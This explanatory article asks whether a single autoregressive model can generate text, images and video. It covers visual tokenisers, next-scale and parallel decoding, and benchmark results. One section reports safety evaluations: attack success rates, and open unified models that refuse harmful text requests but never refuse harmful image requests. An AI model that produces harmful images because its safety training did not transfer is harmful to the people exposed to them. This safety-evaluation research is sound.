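# Can one autoregressive language model generate text, images and video, and would language-model safety methods carry over?

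## What is the claim that one model can do text, images and video?

A language model writes by predicting the next small piece of text, adding it to what came before, and predicting again. The same procedure can in principle produce images, sound or video, if someone first finds a way to represent them as sequences. OpenAI described this idea in March 2025, when it released GPT-4o's image generation to the public. The first sample image on the launch page, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), shows a woman at a whiteboard, and the writing on it begins: "Suppose we directly model p(text, pixels, sound) with one big autoregressive transformer."

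The words on the board the model drew came from the prompt and were almost a year old. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI president shares first image generated by GPT-4o*, Greg Brockman had posted a GPT-4o picture of a blackboard with the same sentence when the model debuted in May 2024.

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. The expression p(text, pixels, sound) is a joint probability, which is how likely a given text, picture and sound are to occur together. A model that has learned this distribution can start from any part of it and fill in the rest, such as a picture from a caption or a caption from a picture. Video isn't on the board, but the argument covers it too, because a video is a sequence of pictures.

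The whiteboard lists four advantages. The model could use all its world knowledge when making pictures, render text in them better, and learn a task from examples in the conversation. The fourth is a "unified post-training stack", meaning that developers could tune the model's text and pictures with one set of tools. Those tools include the ones that teach a chatbot to decline dangerous requests, so this advantage concerns safety as well as engineering.

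Underneath, the board lists two drawbacks, "varying bit-rate across modalities" and "compute not adaptive". A page of 3,000 characters takes up about 3 kilobytes. An uncompressed colour picture 1,024 pixels square takes up about 3 megabytes, a thousand times as much, and a good deal of that may be plain sky or wall. A standard transformer nevertheless uses the same computation on every step, whether the step determines the shape of an eye or adds another patch of blue. The fixes on the right-hand side of the board are to model compressed representations instead of raw pixels and to pair the transformer with "a powerful decoder". A small diagram at the bottom runs from tokens to transformer to diffusion to pixels, which adds a second kind of model to the one big autoregressive transformer at the start of the board.

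### Tokens, prediction and noise

A token is one item from a finite list of symbols. For text, the list holds words and fragments of words. Images have no ready-made list, because colour and brightness vary continuously. *Next Token Prediction Towards Multimodal Intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution, a visual tokeniser. One network (the encoder) maps an image to entries in a finite codebook of visual symbols, and another (the decoder) turns those entries back into pixels.

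Once everything is tokens, a caption and its picture form a single sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_N, and the probability of the whole sequence splits into a product:

p(x) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This factorization is exact because it is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution and any ordering of the tokens. One network, with one set of weights, then estimates every factor in the product. A model is autoregressive if it generates a sequence one step at a time, conditioning each step on everything before it.

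Suppose the caption has n tokens and the picture has m. Then

p(caption, picture) = ∏ₜ₌₁…ₙ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) × ∏ₜ₌ₙ₊₁…ₙ₊ₘ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The left-hand product is an ordinary language model, and the right-hand product is a text-to-image generator. If the image comes before the caption, the same formula describes a captioning model. The mathematics does not distinguish text from images.

*Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the training loss as the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions. The token that actually came next adds 0.69 to the loss if the network gave it a probability of 0.5, but only 0.11 if the network gave it 0.9. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total, and the calculation is the same for text tokens and image tokens.

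The idea is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI's first DALL-E (2021) predicted image tokens after the tokens of a caption, and Google's Parti (2022) did the same, but both only turned text into images. OpenAI's later DALL-E models used diffusion instead. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, mixed text and image tokens in one sequence so that a single network could read and produce both. Meta's public release left out the weights for generating images, according to Nathan Lambert's *GPT-4o's images and lessons from native input-output multimodality* (2025).

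A diffusion model has no next token in this sense. Its developers take a clean image and add random noise step by step until only noise is left:

xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here t is the noise step, whereas in the autoregressive formula it was the position in a sequence. βₜ sets how much noise step t adds, and ε is a new random draw from a normal distribution. The network receives a noised image and t, and learns to predict the noise in the image. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little from the whole image at each step. Flow matching, a closely related method, learns a path from noise to image.

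This difference makes it harder to use a single post-training stack. Many tuning methods for language models raise or lower the probability of each token given the ones before it, and a diffusion model does not supply these left-to-right probabilities. Developers can adapt the methods, but it takes work. For example, Zhao and colleagues describe MMaDA, a model that generates both text and images by diffusion, and introduce a reinforcement-learning algorithm adapted to diffusion to train it.

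### What "unified" covers

A modality is a kind of data, such as text, images or video, and a unified model is one model that both interprets and generates more than one of them. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) formally define a unified model as one that supports at least one understanding task and at least one generation task. This definition covers the model's inputs and outputs, but not how it generates an image.

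In the fully autoregressive design, which OpenAI describes in its opening sentence, a single transformer predicts both text and image tokens. *DiFuse* (2026) lists Chameleon, Emu3 and Janus-Pro as examples.

A hybrid model generates text autoregressively and images by diffusion or flow matching. Transfusion and Bagel do both inside one transformer, which *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) calls deep fusion. OmniGen2 and Qwen-Image use a much looser connection, in which a model that reads text and images passes its internal activations to a separate diffusion model that generates the image. *Argus-Unified* (2026) does not count a design as fully unified if it puts a separate diffusion model on top of a pretrained one. It describes such designs as loosely coupled.

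In the loosest version of the claim, a language model calls a separate image model and sends it only text. ChatGPT worked this way with DALL·E 3. Lambert explains that the chat model rewrote the user's request into a more detailed prompt and passed it on, but it could not pass on a picture from the user because the two systems did not share internal representations. This setup also made faults hard to trace. If someone asked for a scene without elephants and got an elephant, the cause could be the rewritten prompt or the image model, and the same was true of pictures that broke the content rules. Training the chat model to behave well does not change the image model's weights, so for safety they are two models, even though they may feel like one assistant to the user.

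A unified model therefore need not be autoregressive. MMaDA and UniDisc, for example, generate even their text by diffusion. Researchers also classify the same models differently. *DiFuse* classifies Bagel as a hybrid, while *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (2026) classifies it as diffusion-based. *DiFuse* also classifies OmniGen2 as a hybrid, but Zhao and colleagues classify it as autoregressive because they sort models by backbone, and its backbone is a language model. A result about "unified models" may therefore not apply to next-token image generation, depending on which component generates the images.

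It is unclear whether GPT-4o generates images purely autoregressively. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts it with DALL·E, a diffusion model, and calls it "an autoregressive model natively embedded within ChatGPT", but the diagram on the whiteboard includes a diffusion stage. Lambert's best guess is that GPT-4o first generates a draft autoregressively, patch by patch, and then passes it to a diffusion model, which starts from that draft instead of from random noise. Yan and colleagues suspect something similar. In *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) they trained a classifier to distinguish images made by the two kinds of decoder, and heise's *Image generator from GPT-4o* reports that they also cited the quality of the textures and the whiteboard. These conclusions are inferred from outputs and hints, but they fit OpenAI's description if "autoregressive" refers to the stage that produces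 the tokens. The transformer would then determine most of what the picture shows and the diffusion stage would fill in how it looks, so a large part of the original claim would still hold.

### Post-training and refusal

After the main training run, a language model can continue almost any text, including harmful text. Post-training is further training that shapes the model's behaviour. Developers show it examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between pairs of answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a reward system scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests or answer them safely.

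A product can refuse a request in two ways, which *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured separately. In a model-level refusal, the model declines in its own output. In a system-level refusal, a filter around the model blocks the request or the result, and the user gets an error message or nothing. Only a model-level refusal is evidence about what the model has learned, because a company can put a filter around any image generator, whatever its architecture. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, describes policy checks before a request reaches the image model, then a monitor that examines both the input images and the finished picture.

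Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that produce a harmful output. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model since superseded, Lee and colleagues measured rates between 5.5% and 12.7% on tasks that end in text, and between 26.4% and 34.8% on tasks that end in an image. The text and image tests started from different lists of harmful targets, so the size of the gap is not a like-for-like measurement. GPT-5 mostly declined text requests in its own words, while every refusal the researchers recorded on image tasks, for both GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5, came from the system around the model.

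### Transfer of methods and transfer of behaviour

"Unified post-training stack" can mean two things, and people often run them together.

(a) If a picture is a sequence of tokens, the techniques developers use to train, tune and test a text generator should also work on an image generator.

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in text should also refuse to draw harmful pictures, because the same weights produce both.

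The mathematical argument for the methods claim is that the loss function does not depend on what a token represents. *Cheers* (2026) explicitly claims that autoregressive unified models inherit language models' scaling laws (the regular way in which they improve with more data and computing power) and reasoning abilities. *Emu3.5* (2025) provides a practical example, a unified model that went through supervised fine-tuning (training on worked examples) and then reinforcement learning, the same sequence that many chatbots follow.

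Shared weights are not enough to establish the behaviour claim. The claim is plausible, since a network that has learned to recognise a request for bomb-making instructions presumably recognises it whether the user wants a paragraph or a diagram. But a typical safety example pairs a harmful request with a written refusal, and training raises the probability of those refusal tokens in that context. The example contains no image tokens, so once the model has started generating an image, it is in a context that text-only safety training did not cover. Experiments are needed to test whether the refusal behaviour carries over.

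Show-o2 is an open model built from the safety-trained language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Peng and colleagues tested it with harmful requests, it explicitly refused 51.9% of those for text but none of those for images, though their automated judge rated 65.9% of the image responses as safe. The lack of image refusals is at least partly due to the model's design. The researchers point out that open unified models generate images in a separate pipeline, which makes refusal difficult because the pipeline returns a picture whenever a user asks for one.

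The methods claim could still be true despite this result. A developer could pair harmful image requests with written refusals, let the model answer an image request in words, and minimise the same loss as before. But the developer would have to supply those examples and change the pipeline, because the refusals learned for text were not enough on their own.

Janus-Pro, which predicts image tokens autoregressively, shows the same split as Show-o2 in the same tests. It explicitly refused 39.8% of harmful text requests and none of the image requests, so the failure isn't limited to hybrid designs like Show-o2's, which generates images by diffusion. A language model can also lose some of its caution in text when it learns to generate images. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responded safely to 98.1% of the harmful text requests, but Peng and colleagues measured 51.4% for Bagel, which uses the same model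 as its backbone.

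## How does a language model produce a picture or a video?

NVIDIA made Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, released in November 2026, by further training its language model Nemotron 3 Nano to predict image tokens. Nemotron 3 Nano has 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), about 3 billion of which are active for any one token. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) describes the image model and its tokeniser in enough detail to follow a picture through the whole process. The model uses the standard sequence of encoder, transformer and decoder that *Visual Autoregressive Generation with Next Token Imagination* (2026) describes.

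### From pixels to tokens

NVIDIA's tokeniser divides an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Its encoder, a transformer with 24 layers, converts each patch into 24 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 24-dimensional space. These coordinates also depend on the surrounding patches, because a transformer combines information from across the image.

The codebook entries are points in the same space. The tokeniser replaces each patch's point f with the number of the nearest codebook entry:

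q = argmin_v ‖c_v − f‖

Here c_v is entry v of the codebook, and q is the token. Many tokenisers learn their codebook along with the encoder. NVIDIA instead used a fixed codebook of 196,560 points from the Leech lattice, a highly regular arrangement of points in 24 dimensions, so the encoder had to learn to place patches near those points.

The decoder turns the chosen codebook points into pixels. NVIDIA trained the encoder and decoder on about 153 million images. One part of the loss is the average difference between the original and reconstructed pixels. Other parts use separate neural networks to penalise reconstructions that look different from the original or look artificial.

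Picking the nearest entry makes the encoder hard to train, because a tiny change in f usually leaves the token unchanged, so the loss doesn't indicate which way to move f. NVIDIA used a common workaround called the straight-through estimator. When training works backwards from the loss to the encoder, this method treats the replacement step as if it had left f unchanged.

A picture 1,024 pixels square has 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches and therefore 4,096 tokens. One choice among 196,560 entries carries log₂ 196,560 ≈ 17.6 bits, so the whole picture comes to

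4,096 × 17.6 bits ≈ 72,000 bits ≈ 9 kilobytes

The raw pixels take up 3.1 megabytes, about 350 times as much as the tokens. Patches of 8 × 8 pixels would preserve more detail, but the transformer would have to predict four times as many tokens.

### What the tokens leave out

A 16 × 16 patch in full colour takes up 6,144 bits before encoding and 17.6 afterwards, so a vast number of different patches share each token. The decoder can work out some of the missing detail from neighbouring tokens and fills in the rest with something plausible. This works well for sky or grass but badly for small print, where a few wrong pixels can turn one letter into another.

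Researchers often measure the damage with the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the original and the reconstruction pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 in an ordinary image, and MSE is the mean squared error. A higher score is better, and an extra 3 decibels (dB) means roughly half the squared error. On about 178,000 images, NVIDIA measured 29.57 dB for its own tokeniser and 26.08 dB for Emu3.5's, which correspond to typical errors of about 8.5 and 12.7 on the 255-point scale. Both tokenisers produce one token per 16 × 16 patch, and Emu3.5's tokens carry 17 bits each, so very little of NVIDIA's advantage can come from storing more data, and most of it must come from the networks and their training.

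The gain was 5.35 dB on charts and diagrams, 5.01 dB on screenshots and 4.63 dB on documents, but only 2.61 dB on natural photographs. Both tokenisers still altered small characters in NVIDIA's examples. *Emu3.5* tests how much text survives encoding and decoding at 512 × 512 pixels. With the model's standard decoder, accuracy was 72% for large text and 13% for small text. A transformer trained on such tokens has the same limit, however well it predicts them.

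PSNR is an incomplete measure, because a slightly blurred reconstruction can score better than a sharp one whose details are a pixel out of place. Another measure, FID, compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and lower is better. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, NVIDIA's tokeniser had a better PSNR than Emu3.5's (24.16 against 22.13 dB) but a worse reconstruction FID (0.86 against 0.55). When NVIDIA doubled the width and height of each image before encoding it, PSNR rose to 28.27 dB and FID fell to 0.42, but each image needed four times as many tokens.

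A larger codebook also keeps more detail. In *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* (2026), reconstruction FID fell from 1.25 to 1.06 as the codebook grew from 1,024 to 16,384 entries. The sequence stays the same length, but each prediction gets harder because the transformer has to spread its probability over more entries and sees each one less often in training. That paper's method predicts the binary digits of an entry's number, 14 of them for 16,384 entries, instead of scoring every entry. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) keeps the full list but groups similar entries, for example 100,000 entries into 16,000 groups, and gives the model partial credit for choosing the right group.

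### Words and pictures in one sequence

Image tokens are extra entries in the transformer's vocabulary. Emu3.5 has 151,854 text tokens and 131,072 image tokens, and each has its own parameters in the layer that reads tokens in and the layer that predicts them. According to *Emu3.5*, these take up 2.9 billion of the model's 34.1 billion parameters. The other 31.2 billion process both text and images.

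There may be little reason to give images a separate output layer. In *NextFlow*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a unified model that ByteDance built from the language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In a small trial before the main training run, they compared a single output layer for text and images with separate ones. The shared layer reached a lower loss on images and about the same loss on text.

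Nemotron-Labs-Image also uses a single sequence, with the prompt first, then any reference images, then the tokens of the new image. NVIDIA trained it in three stages, raising the maximum image size from 256 to 512 to 1,024 pixels square. In every stage, 90% of the examples trained the model to generate an image from text, and 10% to generate one from text and images. No examples trained it to generate text. The model therefore shows that a language model can learn to generate images, but it is weaker evidence that one model can generate both text and images. Emu3.5 and NextFlow are stronger evidence for that because their training mixed the two tasks.

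The model generates a picture as it would a sentence, sampling one token at a time. After 4,096 tokens, the decoder turns them into pixels, which takes NVIDIA's tokeniser 37 milliseconds on an A100 chip. Sampling the tokens takes nearly all the time. Emu3.5 took 512 seconds to generate 4,096 tokens with a plain implementation and 120 seconds with optimised software.

Unlike text, a picture has no built-in order, so designers have to choose one. They usually choose raster order, which runs from left to right and top to bottom. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, object that image tokens depend on each other in both directions, while an autoregressive model assumes that each token depends only on earlier ones. This objection is too strong mathematically, because the chain rule of probability holds for any order. Their practical objections are better. Raster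 order puts a patch 64 places away from the one directly below it, even though the two are neighbours in the picture, and a model trained only in raster order cannot fill in the top of a picture from the bottom.

### The length of a video

Five seconds of video at 24 frames a second is 120 frames, or 491,520 tokens at 4,096 tokens per frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a video tokeniser can also compress in time. If each set of 4,096 tokens covers four frames, the total falls to 122,880.

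NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Labs-Image on sequences of 81,920 tokens, enough for exactly 20 images at this resolution. Emu3.5 has a context length (the longest sequence it can process) of 32,768 tokens, enough for eight images. Without compression in time, 20 images make less than a second of video, and eight make a third of a second. Even with fourfold compression in time, the five-second clip would not fit into either model's sequence. If the frames were also reduced to 512 × 512 pixels, the clip would take 30,720 tokens, which would fit into Emu3.5's context and leave about 2,000 tokens for the prompt.

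Generation time is as much of an obstacle as sequence length. Emu3.5 takes 120 seconds to generate a frame token by token, so 120 frames would take four hours, even if it did not slow down as the sequence grew.

Emu3.5 avoids the problem by generating only keyframes as tokens. A separate diffusion model then produces the continuous video, guided by the keyframes and, optionally, by text about what happens between them. The team extracted an average of 0.27 keyframes per second from the training videos, or about one every four seconds. Emu3.5 can therefore generate images purely autoregressively, but it combines autoregression with diffusion to make video.

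### From coarse to fine

Tian and colleagues proposed a different order, next-scale prediction, in their VAR model. Their tokeniser represents an image as a series of grids r₁, r₂, …, r_K, from a single token up to full resolution. It shrinks the encoder's output to the size of the smallest grid and replaces the result with codebook entries. It then enlarges those entries, subtracts them from the encoder's output and encodes the remainder in the next grid in the same way. The decoder reconstructs the image from the sum of the enlarged entries across all the grids.

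The transformer predicts a whole grid at a time:

p(r₁, r₂, …, r_K) = ∏ₖ p(rₖ | r₁, …, rₖ₋₁)

The model takes one step per grid. NextFlow uses 18 grids for an image 1,024 pixels square, the largest of them 64 × 64 tokens. The grids total about 10,000 tokens, more than twice as many as raster order uses, but the model generates them in 18 steps instead of 4,096. Zhang and colleagues report that each image takes five seconds.

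Tian and colleagues calculate that the computation for an n × n grid grows as n⁶ in raster order and as n⁴ with next-scale prediction, so doubling n would multiply the work by 64 or by 16. However, the n⁶ figure applies only if the model reprocesses the entire sequence for every new token. Language models normally store and reuse their earlier results, which reduces the growth in computation for attention (the operation that compares tokens with each other) to n⁴ in raster order too. The practical gain comes mostly from generating many tokens in parallel in a few large steps, which suits modern chips, instead of taking thousands of small steps. *MVAR* (2025) points out that next-scale models still use a lot of memory and computation, partly because they attend to all the earlier grids when generating each new one, even though each grid depends mainly on the one just before it.

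Coarse grids determine the layout of a picture but contain few tokens. The 8 × 8 grid has 64 and the 64 × 64 grid has 4,096, so a loss that weights every token equally mostly measures fine detail. When Zhang and colleagues moved from 256-pixel to 512-pixel training, the overall image loss fell, but the loss on the coarse grids rose and the pictures became distorted. They fixed this by dividing each token's weight by (h × w)^0.9, where h and w are the height and width of its grid. The largest grid then counts 2.3 times as much as the smallest, which has a single token, instead of 4,096 times.

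Another drawback of next-scale prediction is that the model samples the tokens within a grid independently, so neighbouring tokens can be inconsistent with each other.

The same scheme extends to video. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) gives each grid a length in time as well as a height and width, so a single image is a grid whose length in time is one.

### Generating all the tokens in parallel

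Emu3.5 kept raster order for its main training, and a later step called discrete diffusion adaptation (DiDA) sped up the finished model. The adapted model starts with a full set of noisy tokens for the image and revises them together over several rounds. It still writes text one token at a time.

To train it for this, the team put each image into the sequence twice, once intact and once with noise in its tokens. The model learns to restore the original tokens from the whole noisy copy and the intact text and images that came before that image. This took only a few billion tokens of training, compared with about 13 trillion for the original pre-training. *Emu3.5* reports that the time per image fell from 512 to 22 seconds, consistent with the team's figure of about 20 times faster, while scores on image benchmarks barely changed. With optimised software for both versions, the time fell from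 120 to 10 seconds, a factor of 12.

### Continuous tokens

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Image Generation without Vector Quantization*, dropped the codebook altogether. Their tokeniser leaves each patch as a list of real numbers, so nothing is lost by rounding to the nearest entry. But there are infinitely many possible values, and the transformer can't give a probability to each. Instead it outputs a vector z, and a small diffusion network turns random noise into the next token with z as its guide. The two networks train together on the loss

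L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(xₜ | t, z)‖²

Here xₜ is the true token with noise added, and ε_θ is the small network's estimate of the noise ε at noise step t. Unlike an ordinary diffusion model, this network denoises each token separately, and the transformer still models how the tokens relate to one another.

The researchers' masked autoregressive (MAR) version also abandons raster order. It generates tokens in random order, several at each step, and each new set can draw on all the tokens generated so far. It produces a 256-pixel image in under 0.3 seconds. UniFluid, a 2025 model from Google researchers, adds the same kind of diffusion head to a language model and keeps ordinary tokens for text. Whether to call such a model autoregressive or hybrid is partly a matter of taste, since each image token depends on earlier ones but is generated by a diffusion process.

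NOVA, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which also developed Emu3.5, applies the idea to video. It predicts one frame after another, and within each frame it generates sets of continuous tokens in random order. The model therefore follows a fixed order only in time, where video has a natural one. Because it works frame by frame, it can also lengthen a clip by predicting more frames.

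### Positions in space and time

A transformer needs information about each token's position. Many language models use rotary position embedding, which rotates the model's internal vectors by angles that depend on a token's place in the sequence. When the model compares two tokens, the result reflects how far apart they are in the sequence. This distance is misleading in a raster-order video with 4,096 tokens per frame, because the same spot in the next frame is 4,096 places away.

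Lumos-1, a 2025 video model from Alibaba researchers, largely keeps the architecture of a language model but gives each visual token separate positions for time, height and width. NextFlow gives each visual token two positions in space and one for the scale of the grid. For text tokens, it repeats the ordinary position three times, so text is processed as before. NextFlow also rescales the coordinates so that a 16 × 16 grid and a 32 × 32 grid cover the same range, which keeps higher resolutions from introducing unfamiliar positions.

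### How errors accumulate

An autoregressive model is trained to predict each token from the true tokens before it, but in use it has only the tokens it has generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Once the model makes a mistake, it is continuing a sequence unlike those it trained on, so further mistakes become more likely.

The longer the output, the more likely it is to contain a mistake that spoils it. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is bad enough to do so, and that mistakes are independent. An image of 4,096 tokens then has a 0.9999^4,096, or about 66%, chance of containing no such mistake. For the compressed five-second clip of 122,880 tokens, the chance is about five in a million. These figures are rough. Real models can recover from some mistakes, which improves the odds, but one mistake also tends to cause more, which worsens them.

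In a next-scale model, an error in a coarse grid can spread to all the finer ones. Zhang and colleagues countered this by adding mistakes to the training data. For 60% of the tokens in each grid, they chose at random among several nearby codebook entries instead of taking the nearest. The transformer still had to predict the nearest entries, so it learned to correct for imperfect choices in earlier grids. This made the images worse at first, and helped only after the team gave the transformer the codebook vectors of each grid separately instead of a running sum of the earlier grids.

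Revising tokens also helps. In plain autoregressive generation, a token is final once the model has sampled it. A model adapted with DiDA can change its tokens in later rounds, and *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* adds an editing step for the same purpose.

### Which designs keep an exact likelihood

Many language-model methods need the probability of the tokens the model produced. Nemotron-Labs-Image computes it exactly by multiplying its next-token probabilities, so NVIDIA could apply a reinforcement-learning objective from language models directly. This is the probability of the tokens, not the pixels, which the decoder produces afterwards. Position encodings like those in Lumos-1 change the network's input, but the probabilities still multiply in the same way.

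Next-scale prediction also gives an exact likelihood. The tokens within a grid are independent given the coarser grids, so their probabilities multiply. But a method that relies on strict left-to-right order would need changes, because each token depends only on the coarser grids.

Models that use continuous tokens lose this property. MAR, UniFluid and NOVA can sample a token and compute a training loss for it, but the diffusion head does not directly output the token's probability. NOVA loses the property because its tokens are continuous, not because it generates video frame by frame. A model that predicted the discrete tokens of each frame one by one would still have an exact likelihood.

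DiDA's tokens are discrete, but it still loses the exact probability of a picture, because many different series of revisions can lead to the same picture and the exact probability would be a sum over all of them. The original Emu3.5 model can still score the finished tokens in raster order, but that score is the probability that the slower original model would have generated the picture, which may differ from the probability under DiDA.

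## Does a single architecture match models built for images or video?

The best next-token image models score about as well as diffusion models released around the same time. Their results against the leading commercial systems of late 2026 are mixed and depend heavily on whether other models plan the picture and choose among several attempts. There is much less evidence for video.

### What GenEval measures

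Researchers often compare image models on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts such as "a photo of a blue TV". *GPT-ImgEval* explains that the benchmark tests composition, meaning whether the right objects appear in the right number, colours and positions. The overall score, which is 1 at best, averages six categories: single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, position, and giving each of two objects its own colour. GenEval doesn't measure beauty or realism.

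Scores from different papers are hard to compare, as with Emu3, a next-token model that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released in 2024 and later described in *Nature*. Zhang and colleagues list its GenEval score as 0.54, while *Emu3.5* lists it as 0.66. The scores differ because the 0.66 was obtained with prompt rewriting, in which a language model expands each short prompt before the image model receives it, according to a table in *OmniGen-AR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

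Rewriting helps diffusion models too. FLUX.1-dev, an open diffusion model, scores 0.66 in *GPT-ImgEval* and 0.82 with rewriting in Zhang and colleagues' table. Its position score rises from 0.22 to 0.68, presumably because a longer prompt states where each object goes. In the table below, a dash means the source does not mention rewriting.

| Model | How it generates images | GenEval | Prompt rewriting |
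|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | next token | 0.39 | – |
| Emu3 | next token | 0.54 | – |
| Emu3 | next token | 0.66 | yes |
| OmniGen-AR (1.5 billion parameters) | next token | 0.63 | – |
| Janus-Pro-7B | next token | 0.80 | – |
| Nemotron-Labs-Image | next token | 0.81 | – |
| NextFlow | next scale | 0.84 | yes |
| Emu3.5 | next token | 0.86 | yes |
| Bagel | hybrid | 0.88 | yes |
| FLUX.1-dev | diffusion | 0.66 | – |
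| FLUX.1-dev | diffusion | 0.82 | yes |
| Qwen-Image | diffusion | 0.87 | – |

Emu3.5 improved on Emu3 by 0.20 under the same conditions, though it has about four times as many parameters. It almost matches Qwen-Image, but it uses rewriting to do so. OmniGen-AR's low score is partly due to its small size. The version with 0.5 billion parameters scores 0.55, the highest among models below one billion in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The larger version scores lower than some models close to its size, such as Show-o at 0.68.

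GenEval has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models well. In the scores NVIDIA collected for *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation*, the open diffusion model Z-Image gets 84% on GenEval and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 gets 89%. On GenEval2, a harder successor, Z-Image gets 31% and GPT Image 2 gets 81%.

### Next-token models against their rivals

BAAI compared Emu3.5 with the leading image models of 2025, and the model's clearest advantage was in drawing text. On CVTG-2K, where each picture must contain two to five pieces of English text, *Emu3.5* reports a word accuracy of 91% for the model, compared with 86% for GPT Image 1, 83% for Qwen-Image and 74% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Emu3.5 achieved this even though its tokeniser destroys most small text. The tokeniser preserves large text much better.

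Text also accounts for Emu3.5's lead on OneIG, a broader benchmark that averages scores for prompt alignment, text, reasoning, style and diversity. Emu3.5 scored 0.564 in English, compared with 0.550 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Without the text category, Gemini would lead slightly, 0.464 to 0.456. Emu3.5's pictures for a given prompt also tend to resemble one another. Its diversity score of 0.151 tied with GPT Image 1's for the lowest of the 15 models.

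In image editing, how the models rank depends on the benchmark. On ImgEdit, which uses GPT-4.1 as the judge, NextFlow (4.49) scored ahead of Emu3.5 (4.41), Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (4.28) and GPT Image 1 (4.20). But on EditCanvas, a larger benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, GPT Image 1 came first (8.67), ahead of Emu3.5 (8.37) and their NextFlow (8.04).

A model that puts everything in one sequence should have an advantage when the output alternates between text and pictures. BAAI tested this by asking ChatGPT to choose between the outputs of Emu3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. ChatGPT preferred Emu3.5's illustrated stories in 49% of cases and Gemini's in 41%, and the rest were ties. For step-by-step visual guides, it preferred Emu3.5 by 52% to 39%. These leads are modest and rest on the judgement of a single AI model.

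Emu3.5's results against GPT Image 2, a newer model, vary widely by benchmark. In NVIDIA's collection, Emu3.5 beats GPT Image 2 on CVTG-2K, on a test of longer text and on OneIG. On BizGenEval, which tests finished slides, charts, webpages, posters and scientific figures, Emu3.5 scores 13.2 and GPT Image 2 scores 83.2. Next-token prediction is unlikely to explain Emu3.5's low score, because the open diffusion models score even lower (Z-Image 8.2, Qwen-Image 6.3 and FLUX.2 Dev 4.9).

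### The image model and the system around it

NVIDIA tested Nemotron-Labs-Image alone and as part of a larger system. In the system, one language model plans the picture, after a web search if the request needs facts or reference images. Nemotron-Labs-Image then generates up to four candidates, and a model that can read images picks the best. NVIDIA ran the system once with its own Nemotron models in these supporting roles and once with OpenAI's GPT-6. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* gives these scores, all out of 100:

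| Benchmark | Image model alone | With Nemotron agents | With GPT-6 agents | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval2 (composition) | 31.7 | 52.6 | 65.4 | 81.0 | 59.0 |
| UniGenBench++ (short prompts) | 77.6 | 88.8 | 93.2 | – | 92.7 |
| LongTextBench (long text) | 94.3 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 97.6 |
| CVTG-2K (several texts) | 84.1 | 89.6 | 92.5 | 90.0 | 77.9 |
| OneIG (general) | 52.8 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 58.3 |
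| Qwen-Image-Bench (general) | 46.4 | 51.3 | 52.5 | 65.2 | 59.3 |
| WISE Verified (knowledge) | 46.3 | 88.6 | 91.5 | – | 87.6 |
| BizGenEval (design) | – | 64.7 | 86.0 | 83.2 | 76.7 |

On its own, the image model beats GPT Image 2 only on OneIG and Google's Nano Banana Pro only on CVTG-2K. With GPT-6 agents, the system beats Nano Banana Pro on six of the eight benchmarks and GPT Image 2 on four of the six where that model has a score. NVIDIA took its rivals' scores from published reports and leaderboards. When two sources disagreed, it used the lower score, which may make its own system look slightly better.

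It is hard to say which column is the fair comparison. If GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro also plan and select internally, the whole system is the better match. But the image model alone is better evidence of whether next-token prediction can equal diffusion, because the same agents could work with a diffusion model.

The biggest gain, 42 points, is on WISE, which tests whether a model can use knowledge that the prompt only implies. For the prompt "Octopus behavior when facing danger", for example, a good picture shows the octopus releasing ink. A planning model can infer this and describe it explicitly to the image model. The higher score may therefore mostly reflect the planner's knowledge, although NVIDIA did not test the planning, search and selection steps separately.

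On its whiteboard, OpenAI promised that a single model would use all its world knowledge when making pictures. Starting from a language model was not enough to achieve this in Nemotron-Labs-Image. On its own, it scores 46.3 on WISE, a test of world knowledge in image generation, which is about the same as Z-Image (45.3) and below Qwen-Image (51.0) and FLUX.2 Dev (56.5).

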